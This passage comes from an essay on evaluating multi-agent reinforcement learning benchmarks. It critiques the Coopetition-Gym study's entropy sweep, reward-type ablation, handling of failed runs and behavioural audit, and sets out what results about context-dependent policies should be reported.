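This is good evidence that too small an entropy bonus did not cause the collapse. Pant and Yu conclude more broadly that the collapse did not result from tuning, but the sweep changed only one setting. The learning rate, the size of the network or the length of training could still have caused it. The collapse also affects only one of the two actions, so the agents may have varied their investment with the situation.

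Even if the highest coefficient had prevented the collapse, IPPO might have taken a random amount in every situation, regardless of context. An evaluator running a sweep like this should therefore measure context dependence at each setting as well as the average action.

### Changing the training reward

A ranking may also depend on the reward that the agents learn from. In Coopetition-Gym, Pant and Yu keep the rules of each game fixed and train every algorithm with three different rewards:

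- With the private reward, each agent receives only its own payoff.
- With the integrated reward, it also receives a share of its partners' payoffs, with larger shares for partners it depends on more.
- With the cooperative reward, every agent receives the average payoff.

Reward-type ablation compares algorithms under different types of reward. In a game based on Apple's App Store, the best algorithm that trains each agent separately beat the best algorithm with centralised training by 8.1% under the private reward. It fell behind by 1.7% under the integrated reward and by 3.5% under the cooperative one. In 11 of the 20 games, the leading type of algorithm changed between the private and integrated rewards.

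If the two types were equally good and noise decided the leader each time, about ten games would show a change, close to the 11 observed. The direction of the changes is better evidence, because the lead passed from separate to centralised training in nine of those 11 games. A split at least that one-sided would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

Reward-type ablation shows whether a ranking of algorithms holds for different objectives, but not whether the policies use context. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, agents trained on their own payoff do best by always defecting, and agents trained on the average payoff do best by always cooperating. The change in reward changes the action they choose, but both policies are constant.

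The evaluator should score all trained policies on the same payoff, whichever reward they learned from. Otherwise the same behaviour can get a higher score under the integrated reward because that reward adds in the partners' payoffs.

Failed runs can also distort the comparison. In the game based on the Apache software project, MADDPG, MATD3 and M3DDPG broke down numerically in all 13 seeds under both the integrated and cooperative rewards, but trained successfully in 35 of 39 runs under the private reward. Pant and Yu mark the failures clearly and leave them out of the rankings, so these algorithms' averages for the collective-action games under the integrated reward exclude the game with by far the largest payoffs. Without that game, ISAC's average would fall from about 1.27 million to about 206,000. A fair ranking would compare algorithms on the same games and report the number of failures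 separately.

### What the behavioural audit measures

Coopetition-Gym also includes a behavioural audit. Pant and Yu introduce it as a record of how trained policies respond to changes, which can distinguish algorithms that earn similar returns in different ways, but the audit they carried out does not match that description.

In the static part, all agents contribute the same fixed percentage, from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, and the audit records their returns. At four of these levels, it also tests whether one agent can gain at its partners' expense by halving its contribution. Pant and Yu report that the results were the same for every algorithm because the audit applies fixed actions and never uses the trained policies' own. It therefore describes the game and cannot show how any policy would respond to a partner. Sixty of its 1,056 runs would have covered every combination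 of game and seed.

The second part tests changes over time, such as cooperating for most of the episode and then defecting. These sequences are scripted too, and the other agents always contribute 50%. Defecting suddenly near the end never benefited the defector at its partners' expense. Gradually reducing contributions did in six games, by at most 0.41%.

Pant and Yu use these results to argue that ISAC's small lead over the best constant action does not come from exploiting the timing of the game. But they did not run ISAC in the audit, and they looked only for cases where one agent gains and its partners lose, so they would have missed a schedule that benefits the whole team.

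With one change, the static audit could test policies. The evaluator would keep the scripted contributions for one agent, let the trained policy control the others, and plot their contributions against the scripted agent's to get a response curve for each seed. A constant policy would produce a flat line, while a policy that matches the scripted agent would produce a rising one. The scripted levels should come in random order within an episode, so that a policy that follows a schedule does not appear to respond to them.

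### What the results allow an evaluator to claim

The claims an evaluator can make about a policy depend on how much using context can raise payoffs on the task and whether the policy's output changes with context.

| Value of context | Policy does not depend on context | Policy depends on context |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | A high return shows that the policy solves the task as scored. It says nothing about whether the algorithm could learn to use context. | The policy uses context, but only the behavioural tests show this. Its return is not evidence, because a context-blind policy could earn as much. |
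| Substantial | The policy misses payoff that context would make available. This training run failed to use context, though other settings might succeed. | If the return is well above the context-blind baseline, the policy uses context to its benefit. If not, it responds to context but gains nothing from doing so. |

The table should classify each seed separately, because six of the mixed algorithm's policies belong in the middle column and four in the last.

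Which row applies to the constant algorithm depends on the context weights, even though its behaviour does not change. When context 1 has 90% of the weight, the value of context is zero for agents with 85% accuracy, so the constant algorithm solves the task. When the weights are equal, the value of context is 0.22, and the constant algorithm captures none of it.

Many benchmark tasks may belong in the upper right cell, at least for memory, because Tessera and colleagues found signs of history use in their audit far more often than they found a benefit from it. Those signs are weak evidence, so some of the agents may instead belong in the middle column.

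The row can also be uncertain because nobody knows the best possible return. The documentation for Coopetition-Gym describes an earlier evaluation of 20 algorithms on ten games, in which always contributing 50% beat every learning algorithm. Context may be worth little in those games, or it may be worth a lot and the algorithms failed to learn to use it. A responsive policy that clearly beat the best constant action would rule out the first explanation.

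### What to report

A benchmark paper that makes claims about responsiveness should report:

- the average return of each algorithm, next to the context-blind baseline and the best known return;
- the return in each context, how often each context occurs, and the weights behind any overall score;
- the return and context dependence of every seed, including the number of failed runs;
- the result of at least one test that changes the observations or the partners;
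- the reward used in training, the payoff used for scoring, and the settings tried for each algorithm;
- the point in training at which the evaluation took place, and the rule for choosing it.

*Territory Paint Wars* (2026), a study of a competitive two-player game, shows why tests with other partners and results from individual seeds matter. One version of its agents won about 50% of games in self-play but only 21.6% against opponents from outside training. The self-play figure was misleading because two players who learn together can each win half their games however badly they play. After a change to the training, win rates against outside opponents ranged from 55.7% to 93.9% across ten seeds. The study compared all ten at the same point in training, chosen in advance to prevent selective reporting.

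### When average return is enough

Average return is the right basis for choosing a policy if only payoff matters and contexts occur as often in the test as they will in use. In the 90/10 task, the constant pair earns about 25% more than the reading pair. Rejecting it for ignoring context would sacrifice that extra payoff for an ability that brings no benefit in this setting. A constant policy also takes little compute to run, is easy to predict, and is unaffected by faulty sensors.

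The choice is only as reliable as the estimate of how often each context will occur. In this example the estimate can be well off without changing the choice, because the constant pair earns more as long as context 1 makes up more than 72.25% of cases. If the operator can later find out which context occurred, they can track that percentage and switch if it falls below the threshold.
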